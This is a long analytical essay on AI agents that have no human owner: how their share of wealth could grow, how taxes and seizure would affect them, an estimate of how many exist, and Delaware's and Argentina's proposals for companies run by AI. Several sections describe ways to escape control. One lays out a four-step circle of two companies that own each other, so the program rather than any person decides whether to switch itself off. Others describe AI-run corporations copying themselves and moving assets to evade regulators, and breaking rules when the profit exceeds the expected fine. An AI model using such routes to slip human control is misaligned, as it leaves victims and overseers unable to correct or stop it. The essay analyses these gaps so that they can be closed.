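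A companion paper, *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), combines an investor's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs in a "survival index". The index is the logarithm of the investor's discount factor minus a measure of how far their beliefs are from the truth. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards nothing. An investor with less accurate beliefs can therefore survive by being more patient.

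Suppose a person and an ownerless agent bet every year on a fair coin, and each spends a fixed fraction of their wealth, as investors do in Blume and Easley's leading example. The person has a discount factor of 0.95, spends 5 per cent a year and knows that the coin is fair. The agent has a discount factor of 0.99, spends 1 per cent a year and wrongly believes that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time. The person's index is −0.051 and the agent's is −0.030, so the agent ends up with nearly all the wealth despite being wrong about the coin. If the agent started with 0.1 per cent of their combined wealth, it would take about 330 years to reach half. If the agent believed that heads came up 65 per cent of the time, the person would end up with nearly all the wealth instead.

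*The Market Organism* covers only discount factors below 1, which excludes an agent that never spends anything on itself, but such an agent is the extreme case of a patient investor. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* describes another market where only the most patient investors eventually remain. The result is also relevant to algorithms, since *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses a similar market to compare different kinds of learning agents. That paper counts an agent as surviving only if its market share stays above some fixed positive level. People could fail that test while getting richer every year. In the growth model with returns of 20 per cent, human wealth grows at 15 per cent a year while the human share falls. People would then have more to spend than ever but risk losing influence.

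### When patient investors do not win

Blume and Easley's result depends on complete markets, in which investors can buy an asset that pays out in any event they care about. In real markets nobody can insure against everything, and Blume and Easley show that the result may then fail. In one of their examples, an investor who is far too optimistic saves too much and comes to dominate the market despite being wrong. Incomplete markets therefore don't reliably protect people from an agent that saves obsessively, even if it does so for a bad reason.

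An ownerless agent would also have access to fewer markets than its rivals, because it may be unable to buy land, shares or insurance. Being willing to wait for returns helps it much less if it can only save in a crypto wallet.

The theory also assumes that the economy has a size limit. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions still hold if the economy grows slowly but may fail if it grows too quickly. The cases in which ownerless agents catch up within a lifetime all involve very fast growth, so the conclusions may not apply to them. The theorems also describe where a market ends up but not when, and governments could change the rules many times before then.

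### Taxes that only owners pay

Taxes can give ownerless agents an advantage even if owners spend nothing. Tyler Cowen argues this in *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023), a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted. If AI agents could work tax-free, as honeybees do, they would have a large competitive advantage over taxed human workers, and people would release too many of them. An owner who disowned an agent but kept using it could even write off the investment as a business expense. Cowen adds that better alignment would worsen this problem, presumably because an owner can safely give up an agent that will keep doing what the owner wants.

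An agent that still serves its former owner isn't ownerless, though. Fagan's untraceable tax-filing program comes closer. Fagan thinks services with traceable owners could decline when competing with such untaxed rivals, particularly if customers see no difference between the two.

The price advantage might be modest. Suppose each service spends $30 to prepare a tax return, and an owner wants $8 of profit after tax. If the tax on profit is 20 per cent, the owned service has to charge $40, while the untaxed one can charge $38 and keep $8. Some customers would switch for $2, but a well-known brand could probably keep many of its customers. The untaxed agent could instead charge $40 and have $10 to reinvest, but then it would give up its lower price. Fagan notes that a government can compete by offering the service itself, as the United States does with free filing for people on lower incomes.

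The untaxed $2 matters more over decades because it compounds. If returns are 20 per cent and are taxed at 20 per cent, an owned agent that pays out a quarter of what is left reinvests 60 per cent of its returns, and its wealth grows at 12 per cent a year. The wealth of an untaxed ownerless agent with no handicap grows at 20 per cent. Such agents would go from 0.1 per cent of all wealth to half in 86 years instead of 138. A handicap of 6 points would no longer reverse the trend, but they would then need about 345 years.

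This calculation assumes that the government spends the revenue. If it invests the money for its citizens instead, the wealth remains in human hands. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) describes US senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of the largest AI companies' equity to a public fund. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, so a small ownerless agent would escape it. But the levy itself would give that agent almost no advantage in the growth model, because it would only move shares from private owners to a public one. Only the part of the fund's returns that the government spent would count as a payout.

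### Owners who don't spend

An owned agent can also retain all its earnings. Many growing companies pay no dividends, and their shareholders get richer because the shares rise in value. An owner who needs cash can sell shares, and if the buyer is a person, human owners as a group hold as many shares as before. Even dividends don't slow the growth of human-owned wealth if people reinvest them. The payout share therefore has to measure what owners as a group consume, not what any single agent pays out.

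The weakest part of the 28-year figure is its assumption about how much owners would consume at very high returns. If returns are 100 per cent and owners spend a quarter of them, they spend the equivalent of 25 per cent of their wealth every year. A person with $10 million would spend $2.5 million in the first year and more than twice that in the next. Some people could keep this up for a while, but it seems unlikely that everyone would.

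It may be more realistic to assume that people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, as investors do in Blume and Easley's model. If people spend 5 per cent of their wealth a year, the payout share is 25 per cent when returns are 20 per cent, but only 5 per cent when returns are 100 per cent. Ownerless agents need 138 years at either rate of return. Faster growth makes everyone richer sooner, but it doesn't make shares of wealth change any faster.

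People might also stop raising their spending once they have all they want. Suppose they spend a quarter of their returns in the first year and the same dollar amount every year after that. Their returns soon far exceed their spending, and the ownerless share never rises above about 0.13 per cent. If their spending grew at 10 per cent a year while returns were 20 per cent, the ownerless share would level off at about 0.2 per cent.

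These calculations make the race look much less frightening, but they depend on human wants indefinitely growing more slowly than human wealth. Rich people have so far kept finding new things to buy, and governments and charities can spend almost any amount. People may also compete for things in fixed supply, such as land in a particular city. If the seller is another person, the money stays with humans, however high the price.

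### Returns that fall as wealth grows

High returns rarely last once they attract a lot of money. As Cowen and Pearson write, "an edge every agent has is not an edge". Competition among capable agents lowers the price of what they sell and raises the price of the computing they all need. This reduces returns for owned and ownerless agents alike, but it hurts ownerless ones more if their handicap stays the same. With a payout share of 25 per cent and a handicap of 3 percentage points, ownerless agents grow faster than owned ones when returns are above 12 per cent and more slowly when they are below it.

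An individual agent can run out of good investments even sooner. The automated newsletter can spend its first few thousand dollars on better software and advertising, but eventually everyone who wants it will have subscribed. A human owner would then invest further profits in other companies. An ownerless agent may not be able to, because Cowen and Pearson expect wealth outside the legal system to be partly trapped, since its holder cannot use it to buy property, enforce contracts or deal safely with an intermediary. Idle money earns nothing, so the handicap on it equals the entire return.

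With a payout share of 25 per cent and no handicap, human wealth must grow about a billionfold before ownerless agents hold half of all wealth, whatever the rate of return. This takes 138 years at returns of 20 per cent and 28 years at 100 per cent. An economy may not be able to grow that much, which would limit the ownerless share. If human wealth grew a thousandfold, a vast increase by historical standards, the ownerless share would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

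A higher payout share makes this limit much weaker. Ownerless agents would reach half of all wealth after a thousandfold increase in human wealth if people consumed half of their returns, but after only a rough doubling if people consumed 90 per cent. The risk is therefore greatest in a society that lives off the returns on its capital and spends nearly all of them.

### Taxing or seizing ownerless wealth

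A state can also tax ownerless agents directly. In the growth model, a tax that took a quarter of ownerless agents' returns would exactly offset owners spending a quarter of theirs, at any rate of return. If owners also paid a 20 per cent tax, the rate for ownerless agents would have to be 40 per cent. Cowen suggests a wealth tax on AIs in case very patient ones accumulate too much, but wants rates well below confiscation because people benefit from good investors. Limiting accumulation and keeping rates low seem compatible, since at returns of 20 per cent, a wealth tax of 5 per cent a year would hold the ownerless share constant and still let the agents' wealth grow at 15 per cent.

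Seizure would work in much the same way. If returns were 20 per cent and people spent 5 per cent of their wealth a year, courts that found and confiscated 5 per cent of ownerless wealth each year would stop its share from growing. But the courts would find the careless agents first. Those left would be good at hiding, by accident or design, so the same effort would catch fewer every year. Fagan proposes letting private finders take ownership of untraceable agents, which would at least give more people a reason to look.

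Collecting a tax from an agent with no owner is harder than choosing the rate. Broughel points out in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, a reply to Cowen and Pearson, that agents have to buy computing and move money, so a government could charge compute providers and payment companies a small fee per transaction. An article quoted on TaxProf Blog describes another option, a tax on tokens, the units of AI processing. Either tax would reach an ownerless agent that rents its model and uses ordinary payment companies. But owned agents would pay the same taxes, so the taxes would narrow the ownerless agent's tax advantage without offsetting what owners spend. Broughel accepts that agents with private hardware, stolen credentials or crypto could avoid such controls.

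An ownerless agent's growth advantage comes from avoiding human consumption and taxes, not from the lack of an owner itself. A family trust that may pay nobody before the year 2200 has human beneficiaries, but with equal returns and taxes it would grow as fast as an ownerless agent that reinvests everything. Alexander's mathematical charity has no owner, but if it spent a quarter of its returns on research, it would grow no faster than an ordinary agent whose owner spends a quarter. People could remove the part of the advantage that comes from consumption by never spending their returns, but then they would benefit little from being rich.

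## How large a share of AI capability and wealth ownerless agents could hold

In the growth model, ownerless agents start with 0.1 per cent of all wealth, a figure taken from Scott Alexander's imaginary charity. That is $500 billion if private wealth worldwide is roughly $500 trillion. Their real share is almost certainly far smaller. Well-known AI investment agents held between about $3,000 and $140,000 each in late 2025, and people ran all of them. There seems to be no published forecast of the ownerless share, so any estimate has to start from assumptions.

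### Number, computing power, assets and income

A forecast of the ownerless share could refer to the number of agents, the computing power they use, the assets they hold or the income they earn. These measures can give very different shares. An agent that has $1 million in bitcoin and runs for an hour a day uses hardly any computing power, while one that spends every dollar on chips may use a lot and have no savings.

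Computing power is the closest of these measures to capability, because an agent with more chips can run a stronger model or more copies of itself. Assets matter most for long-run influence, since an agent can reinvest or save them. Income determines whether an agent can keep running once its launcher has gone.

The number of agents is the least informative measure, partly because it is so easy to increase. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents that people registered under the ERC-8004 standard. All 10,000 appeared within 7.7 hours on 29 January 2026. Just 394 wallets owned them, and one wallet had 779. Liu could retrieve a readable description for only 72. Even an accurate count would treat a program that sends one email a week as equal to one that rents a data centre. It is also unclear whether an agent that runs a thousand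 copies of itself should count once or a thousand times.

### The nearest published forecasts

The closest thing to a numerical forecast is a fictional scenario. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative to the AI 2027 scenario, describes about 100,000 "rogue" AIs by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027, all copying themselves between computers without human control. Most of them earn money, and most of the earners send some of it to whoever launched them, so they would be borderline cases rather than clearly ownerless agents. November 2026 has passed without any public sign of a population that large.

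Forecasting sites have asked related questions. Metaculus's *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million…"* (2024) asks whether an AI will turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, before 2030. In July 2025 the forecast, from 58 people, was 17.8 per cent, though that figure is now rather old. The question is about an agent's ability to earn, and an AI that succeeded might give all the money to its user. A small prediction market, *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?*, stood at 38 per cent in December 2025 after very little trading. Its outcome would be weak evidence about the ownerless share, because an agent can already hold money through a private key or a company.

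### Registered agents and their payments

By 13 May 2026 people had registered 173,473 agents under ERC-8004 on three blockchains, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Most were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file describing them, and an agent without a link on its first day rarely got one later. Only 3 per cent of agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file that listed any service.

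The register lists an owner for every agent, but only as a wallet address. The wallet might belong to a person, a company, the agent itself, or a platform that registers agents for other people. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Readers therefore cannot tell from the register whether an agent is ownerless or has an owner who never checks on it.

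Payments look like a better measure, since an agent that buys things is at least running. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made through the x402 payment system on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. A looser count on Solana, another blockchain, added 49.5 million payments worth $9 million.

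Ling and colleagues then traced where the money on Base came from and where it went. About 21 per cent of the payments were fictitious, meaning a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of linked wallets. In the largest group, one funder sent money to 337 wallets. They made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98 per cent of the money to the funder.

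Only $187,861 of the $44.1 million can be shown to have gone from unconnected buyers to sellers listed in the main public catalogue. The total is at most $20.3 million if we count every payment that was not provably fictitious. Even that figure measures what agents spend rather than what they earn, because the seller may be an ordinary company that charges for data.

Ling and colleagues could not have identified ownerless agents, since nothing on the blockchain shows who controls a payment. Genuine agents and scripts that inflate the numbers both make tiny, regular, automatic payments. The tracing does offer some evidence of ownership, because when money returns to the wallet that supplied it, somebody is probably still collecting it. Ling and colleagues do not claim that each group of wallets has one controller, as a platform that manages its customers' wallets may fund them all from one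 account.

### Money in agents' wallets

The best figures on assets come from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto projects that present themselves as AI investment agents. On 30 November 2025, AIXBT, an agent that suggests trades on social media, had $3,393. Eliza, a trading agent, had $138,957. Truth Terminal had $17,485, a tiny fraction of its wallet's reported value at the start of the year, though it may have held more elsewhere. Giza, which invests its users' money, managed $6.9 million across 30,000 agents, an average of about $230 each.

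These sums are far smaller than the often-quoted market valuations, such as the $8.6 billion that Xia and colleagues cite for blockchain-based AI agents in December 2024. Eliza's token peaked at a value of $2.7 billion, while the agent's treasury peaked at $23 million. For another agent, Axelrod, the token's peak value was about 10,000 times the treasury's. Yu and colleagues work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, or Ava Labs, a blockchain company. Such firms would probably prefer higher figures, which makes these low ones easier to believe.

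None of this money is known to be ownerless. Identifiable teams or DAOs operated every agent in the sample, and Giza's users are its agents' principals. Yu and colleagues also could not tell from public records whether software or a person had started a particular trade. They chose mostly projects with many users or valuable tokens. An ownerless agent such as a forgotten trading program is unlikely to have either, so their method would miss it.

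### The world's supply of AI chips

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), an article in a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts global AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026. That is the computing power of about 20 million H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Epoch estimates that the total tripled in 2025. Its estimates cover chips that five suppliers have sold or delivered, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so the total may include some that nobody is using.

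Epoch's figures also show who owns the chips: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of how much computing power five leading AI developers use. Neither set of figures identifies the agents that run on the chips. If an ownerless agent rented a chip from Amazon, the chip would still count as Amazon's.

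### An estimate from launches, survival and size

Nobody has counted ownerless agents, so an estimate has to multiply several guesses. The table starts with the number of working agents that people launch in a year and that have their own money. It multiplies that number by the share that have no principal from the start or soon lose theirs, and then by the share of those still running a year later.

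| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working agents launched in a year | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with no principal | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Share still running after a year | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| **Ownerless agents left** | **0.1** | **100** | **50,000** |
| Average assets | $200 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| **Total assets** | **$20** | **$2 million** | **$50 billion** |
| **Share of $500 trillion** | **Almost zero** | **0.0000004%** | **0.01%** |
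| Average computing power (H100 equivalents) | 0.02 | 0.6 | 8 |
| **Total computing power** | **0.002** | **60** | **400,000** |
| **Share of 20 million H100 equivalents** | **Almost zero** | **0.0003%** | **2%** |

The low figure for launches is based on ERC-8004. At the pace of its first three and a half months, people would register about 600,000 agents a year. If 0.9 per cent of those were genuinely engaged, the same share as in the existing register, there would be about 5,500 a year. The middle case assumes ten times that number because many agents never register, and the high case allows for very fast growth.

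There is no data on the share with no principal, so 2 per cent is a guess. It may be too high, since builders have usually kept either the keys or the income. For the high case, it would have to become common for builders to give up control, perhaps because doing so attracts customers.

The x402 catalogue provides a rough base rate for survival. In June 2026 Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of 910 web hosts listed for Base, and 52 per cent still asked for payment. The high case uses 50 per cent, which is probably too optimistic for ownerless agents because most of these hosts presumably have owners who can restart a server, and some had probably been listed for only a few months. Earnings suggest a lower rate, since only 97 of the 811 recipients found through the listings (12 per cent) had ever received $100. That would pay for less than four months of a $28-a-month server, so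 even the middle case's 10 per cent may be too high.

Lost cryptocurrency shows how easily people lose track of digital money, but using it as a base rate for ownerless wealth would greatly exaggerate how much money ownerless agents can use. People have lost the keys to large amounts of bitcoin, and software can't spend those coins either, so they give nobody any influence. An ownerless agent still has the key to its money.

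The figures for average assets are close to the holdings of a Giza agent, the holdings of Truth Terminal, and the peak treasury of a trading agent called kotopia. For computing power, the middle case takes the budget of $30 a day from samiopenlife's ledger and assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, so the agent could rent one for 15 hours a day. The low case assumes a budget of $1 a day, and the high case gives each agent a server with eight H100s.

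The true figures for 2026 probably lie between the low and middle cases, since nobody has yet proved that even one rich ownerless agent exists. The high case is more useful as a stress test than as an estimate. Its $50 billion is about 1,800 times the combined peak treasuries of the ten prominent agents that Yu and colleagues examined. The agents would also need about $7 billion a year to rent their chips. If they earned all of that through x402, independent payments on Base would have to grow to more than 250 times Ling and colleagues' upper bound.

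The high case gives ownerless agents a much larger share of computing power than of wealth, because all the world's AI chips are worth only a small fraction of its total wealth. Ownerless agents could therefore become a noticeable part of the AI industry while owning almost none of the world's wealth. Their chips would also be easier to take away. If the five biggest chip owners refused to serve them, the agents would have to get their 400,000 H100 equivalents from the other 29 per cent of the supply, and would use about 7 per cent of that remainder.

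The table includes only one year's launches. If the number of launches stayed the same each year and the survivors kept disappearing at the same rate, agents launched in earlier years would add a ninth to the middle total and double the high one.

### Why average wealth matters most

The estimate of wealth depends more on average assets per agent than on any other assumption. Going from the low figure to the high one multiplies the total by 5,000, while the same change multiplies it by 200 for the number of working agents and by 50 each for survival and the share with no principal. Average size per agent also matters most for computing power, where it multiplies the total by 400. These ranges are guesses, but the range for assets has to be wide because known treasuries have ranged from a few thousand dollars to $23 million.

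A single rich agent could hold more money than all the others combined. An ownerless agent with as much money as Eliza had at its peak would have more than ten times the total in the middle case. A single bequest of $1 billion to a program would multiply that total by about 500.

For now, ownerless agents' share of wealth also depends far more on what people hand over to them than on what they reinvest. In the growth model's 138-year case, agents that started with $2 million of the world's $500 trillion would need about 250 years to reach 0.1 per cent. If people instead launched enough new agents to double the agents' total wealth every year, and world wealth stayed the same, it would take 18 years.

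### Signs that would raise or lower the estimate

The clearest reason to raise the estimate would be an agent that made a profit for a full year while no human could take the surplus or change its instructions. Outsiders would need accounts that included the costs of model use and advertising, and good evidence about who held the key, to confirm this. One such agent would show that this is possible, and several from unrelated builders would be a reason to assume a survival rate well above 10 per cent.

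A single large gift could make the average in the middle case much too low, for example if someone sent $20 million to an agent's wallet and credibly destroyed their own copy of the key.

Changes in the x402 data could also be informative, especially a rise in the number of sellers that have earned more than $100 from unconnected buyers. A rise in the number of payments shouldn't affect the estimate, because Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million could be reproduced for about $356,000 in network fees. Nor should more registrations, unless the new agents did some work. The main indicator for computing power is the number of chips belonging to hosts that accept crypto and don't ask for a name.

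The estimate should fall if large hosts and model companies start requiring a named person for every account and checking each year that this person is still there, because forgotten agents would then stop sooner. It should also fall if investigators keep finding that someone holds the key to the agents that seem most independent.

Hosting companies could test the 2 per cent guess. System administrators who find a server that nobody can explain sometimes switch it off and wait to see who complains. A host could switch off a random sample of unattended agents for a week, after checking that the interruption would do no harm. Some owners wouldn't notice within a week, so the test would overstate the number of ownerless agents. But if owners complained about nearly every agent, that would be strong evidence that few are ownerless.

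## Delaware's and Argentina's proposals for companies run by AI

In June 2026 two governments considered letting AI agents run companies openly, rather than through the gaps in existing law that Bayern's methods rely on. A draft bill in Delaware would create a new kind of company that is run by an AI agent and must have exactly one owner. In Argentina, President Javier Milei called for "non-human corporations", but it is less clear whether those would need an owner.

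### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which could own property and make contracts. An AI agent would manage the company "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company's only member would choose the agent, and could modify it and withdraw the company's profits. The member could be a living person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC.

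AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that exempts a few businesses from some rules while officials watch the results. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, would decide whom to admit. The sandbox would last 30 months, and no single test could last more than 24. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the company dissolved, even on the broad ground that its conduct harmed the state's interests. The member could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary would chair, but not to a court.

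An AIC in the sandbox probably could not sell anything to ordinary people. It could test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft defines entities to exclude individuals. Fagan's newsletter would therefore lose all its individual subscribers. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, when the test ends and that Delaware does not endorse it.

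The agent would have to document every action in a signed record, though an electronic mark would count as a signature. The member would have to keep these records for at least two years after the test. Because the agent writes the records itself, they are only as reliable as the agent. But the draft would also help victims by having courts presume that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Victims would then have less need to search the records for evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

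### Who would pay for harm

The member would normally not have to pay the company's debts, as with an ordinary LLC. The draft goes further by stopping victims from arguing that the company was merely the member's tool or representative, as long as the company had enough capital when the harm occurred. Even then, a member would be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business outside its stated purpose if the member should have known about it.

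To have enough capital, a company must be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or something close to it. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, so nobody can yet tell how strict the rule would be.

The member would also have to keep topping up the company, and the company's creditors could enforce this duty. Suppose the required margin is $100,000, and an AIC with $200,000 in cash loses a lawsuit for $1 million. The member would have to pay in just over $900,000 to restore the margin. Read literally, the duty would undo most of the member's protection from the company's debts. A court might therefore read it more narrowly, but ideally legislators would settle the point first.

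In either case, the member can meet the duty only as far as its own assets allow, so an LLC with no money couldn't top up anything. An applicant would have to prove that it has enough capital of its own when it applies, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

### Clauses that keep an owner in place

None of Bayern's main devices would work with AICs alone. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, rather than after 90 days, as under the uniform act, and its operating agreement cannot change this. Two AICs cannot own each other, because no AIC may be a member of another. An AIC can have only one member, which also rules out Bayern's company with 1,000 powerless members.

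Membership would end automatically if the member died, went bankrupt or, if it was a company, dissolved. If the dead woman had owned her newsletter through an AIC, the company would have dissolved on the day she died. But the software would still be running, and the state's register would not change until somebody filed a notice. The company would owe an annual tax of $1,000, about a month of the newsletter's income, and an agent could pay that automatically. Her legal representative could wind up the company but would not have to.

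An AIC would also need a human or another company to sue on its behalf. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. But under the June draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. If the member vanished, the agent could not sue a thief who emptied its wallet, though it could still be sued.

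The draft requires the applicant to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent, and to describe its emergency measures. The committee judges whether the plan is sufficient, but nobody has to demonstrate that the applicant can switch the agent off. TEE_HEE's makers could have sworn to this ability honestly because they could unplug the machine, but someone who had released an agent onto hundreds of independent hosts could not.

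By default, an AIC dissolves whenever its member decides to dissolve it. The draft prevents the operating agreement from changing the rules on dissolution by a court or for lack of a member, but it doesn't protect the member's own power to dissolve the company. A founder could therefore write an agreement in which the member gives up that power, and only the committee could object.

### An ordinary LLC as the only member

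The draft's membership rules cover an AIC's members but not the people who own those members. In the sandbox, only entities may apply, so an AIC's member would never be a human. If the human owner of a member LLC died, the LLC could remain the AIC's member, so the AIC would not dissolve.

A founder could use this to rebuild Bayern's circle of companies:

1. The founder registers an ordinary Delaware LLC whose operating agreement hands its decisions to a program.
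2. The LLC gains admission to the sandbox and forms an AIC, with itself as the only member and the same program as manager.
3. The LLC admits the AIC as its second member.
4. The founder withdraws from the LLC.

The LLC and the AIC would then own each other. This wouldn't break the rule against one AIC owning another, because the LLC isn't an AIC. Each company would have exactly one member, so neither would dissolve. The program would also regain access to the courts, since it could have the LLC sue on the AIC's behalf. The LLC swore that it could terminate the agent, but the program would now decide whether the LLC did so.

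*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the current approach to responsibility for AI, which is to trace every action to a legal person and rely on legal persons ultimately being tied to humans. In the circle of companies, a victim could trace the agent's actions to two legal persons and still find no human. The paper also points out that punishment works poorly on a system with no body or feelings.

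The committee would probably reject such a plan if it knew about it. An applicant has to name a human contact and disclose the criminal records of its key personnel, and the committee can ask for anything else it wants, including the names of the owners. The AIC's registered agent must also have contact details for a "member representative", who has to be a living person. But this representative need not own or control anything, so it could be a hired lawyer. The draft doesn't expressly require anyone to report a change in the member's ownership, so the founder could withdraw after the committee had approved the application.

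Officials could check a few dozen companies by telephoning their owners, but this would not work if the form became popular in a state with nearly 2.3 million registered businesses (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). If Delaware ever makes AICs permanent, it should require every chain of owners to end with a living person and make members report any change. Registers of beneficial owners try to record the same information for ordinary companies.

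For now, the gap matters more because other laws might copy it than because it is likely to produce ownerless agents. A founder who wanted to create one would probably not apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The draft leaves ordinary LLC law unchanged, so the founder could use a pair of ordinary LLCs instead.

### The case for the bill and Norm Ai's part in it

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI agents for legal and compliance work. In 2023 Nay argued in *Science* that several states' laws do not clearly bar a company run entirely by an AI agent. He and Patibanda-Sanchez now argue that a ban would fail and that it would be better to give such agents a recognised legal form. Victims could then sue a company that has capital, and officials could see what the agent was doing.

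This could help in a case like Manfred's company, whose owner the public cannot identify. An AIC's founding document would be public and name the member, and the company's name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. A customer would at least know that software ran the business and which person or company to ask about it.

Both supporters have an interest in the outcome. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and a company that sells AI agents for legal work might well find customers among firms run by AI. Patibanda-Sanchez would both promote and regulate the new companies. As Secretary of State, she would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members and set the minimum capital. The committee would write the final report on whether its own programme had worked. An independent evaluation would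 be more convincing, especially in a state that earns so much from registering companies.

Outsiders would find it hard to do that evaluation. Under the bill, Quinn reports, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records that companies submit. The public could look up the name of an AIC's member but could not read the AIC's application, including whatever it told the committee about its owners or its off switch.

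### Congress's questions and the status of the bill

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The letter doesn't prevent Delaware from acting, since American states write their own company law, but Congress could override that law if enough members objected.

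Accounts differ on how far the bill has got. On 19 November Quinn described it as a draft not yet introduced in the General Assembly. On 7 December Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, wrote that it had cleared a legislative subcommittee. Both could be right if the subcommittee was reviewing a draft before its introduction. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to become law, which is 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.

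If the draft passes, it would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. It doesn't specify what would happen to the property of an AIC that still existed then. Members have to wind down their tests, but the end of a test is not a listed ground for dissolving the company.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Milei's proposal sounds more radical. Landymore (2026) reports in *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI* that he wants corporations run completely by AI agents. A news report that Markovic links to describes the plan as a draft corporate law that requires no human boss.

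Both descriptions concern who manages the company. A company with no human boss can still have human shareholders who receive its profits and can close it, as an AIC with a human-owned member would. A company with no human shareholders would be the same as Bayern's device, but with a government's approval. "Non-human corporation" could mean either kind of company, and it is unclear which Argentina would allow.

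| | Delaware | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Draft bill of 2 June 2026 | President's proposal of June 2026 |
| Who runs the company | An AI agent chosen by the member | AI agents |
| Human directors | None needed | Apparently none needed |
| Owner | Exactly one member, which may be a company | Unclear |
| Human representative | A living person whom the registered agent can contact | Unclear |
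| Capital | A minimum set by the Secretary of State | Unclear |
| Time limit | A 30-month sandbox | Unclear |

Three details would settle whether the Argentine law permits ownerless agents: whether every company needs a shareholder, what happens when the last shareholder disappears, and whether the chain of shareholders must end with a human. If the law does not address the last point, a founder could try the same circle of companies as in Delaware, possibly without a committee to stop it.

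### Companies that can copy themselves

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, oppose all companies run by AI. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that almost any rights for AI systems, including those that come with running a company, would lead towards humans losing power. At least four American states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, but Markovic points out that these bans offer little protection, because a machine corporation, or "M-corp", would be an ordinary company run by software.

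Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, calls proposals like Delaware's shortsighted because companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several hundred years, and an AI in charge of a company would inherit them. These include the right to spend money on influencing elections. If a human owns the company, this spending is much like any other corporate donation, except that software chose the recipient. If nobody owns it, the money could influence who governs without serving any living person.

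The objection most relevant to ownerless agents concerns enforcement. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre expect an M-corp to break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, since nobody in the company can go to prison. Suppose a breach earns $500,000, and the company has a 25 per cent chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is $250,000, so the breach is profitable on average. A human manager might still refuse because of the risk of prison. If the company has only $100,000 left when it is fined, it can lose no more than that, and its expected loss falls to $25,000.

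This contrast is somewhat overstated, because managers of ordinary companies rarely go to prison for breaking regulations. But some rules depend heavily on the threat of prison, and an M-corp could also make itself much harder to fine.

In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits DAOs, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets the regulators could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold those assets. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many users of a computer network, though here each identity is a real company with the right to sue.

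The idea that copies protect each other is older than the current proposals, as LoPucki's example of ten jurisdictions shows. Copies can also be cheap. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an estimate that in some jurisdictions a founder can form a company in an hour for $70. At that price, a thousand copies would cost $70,000.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI-run corporations pose no special problem of control because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. That is true of a single company in a single place, but Delaware could not dissolve an AIC from the Marshall Islands. Dissolution also ends only the company's legal existence. The program would keep running and still have the key to any crypto wallet, so it could continue under another name.

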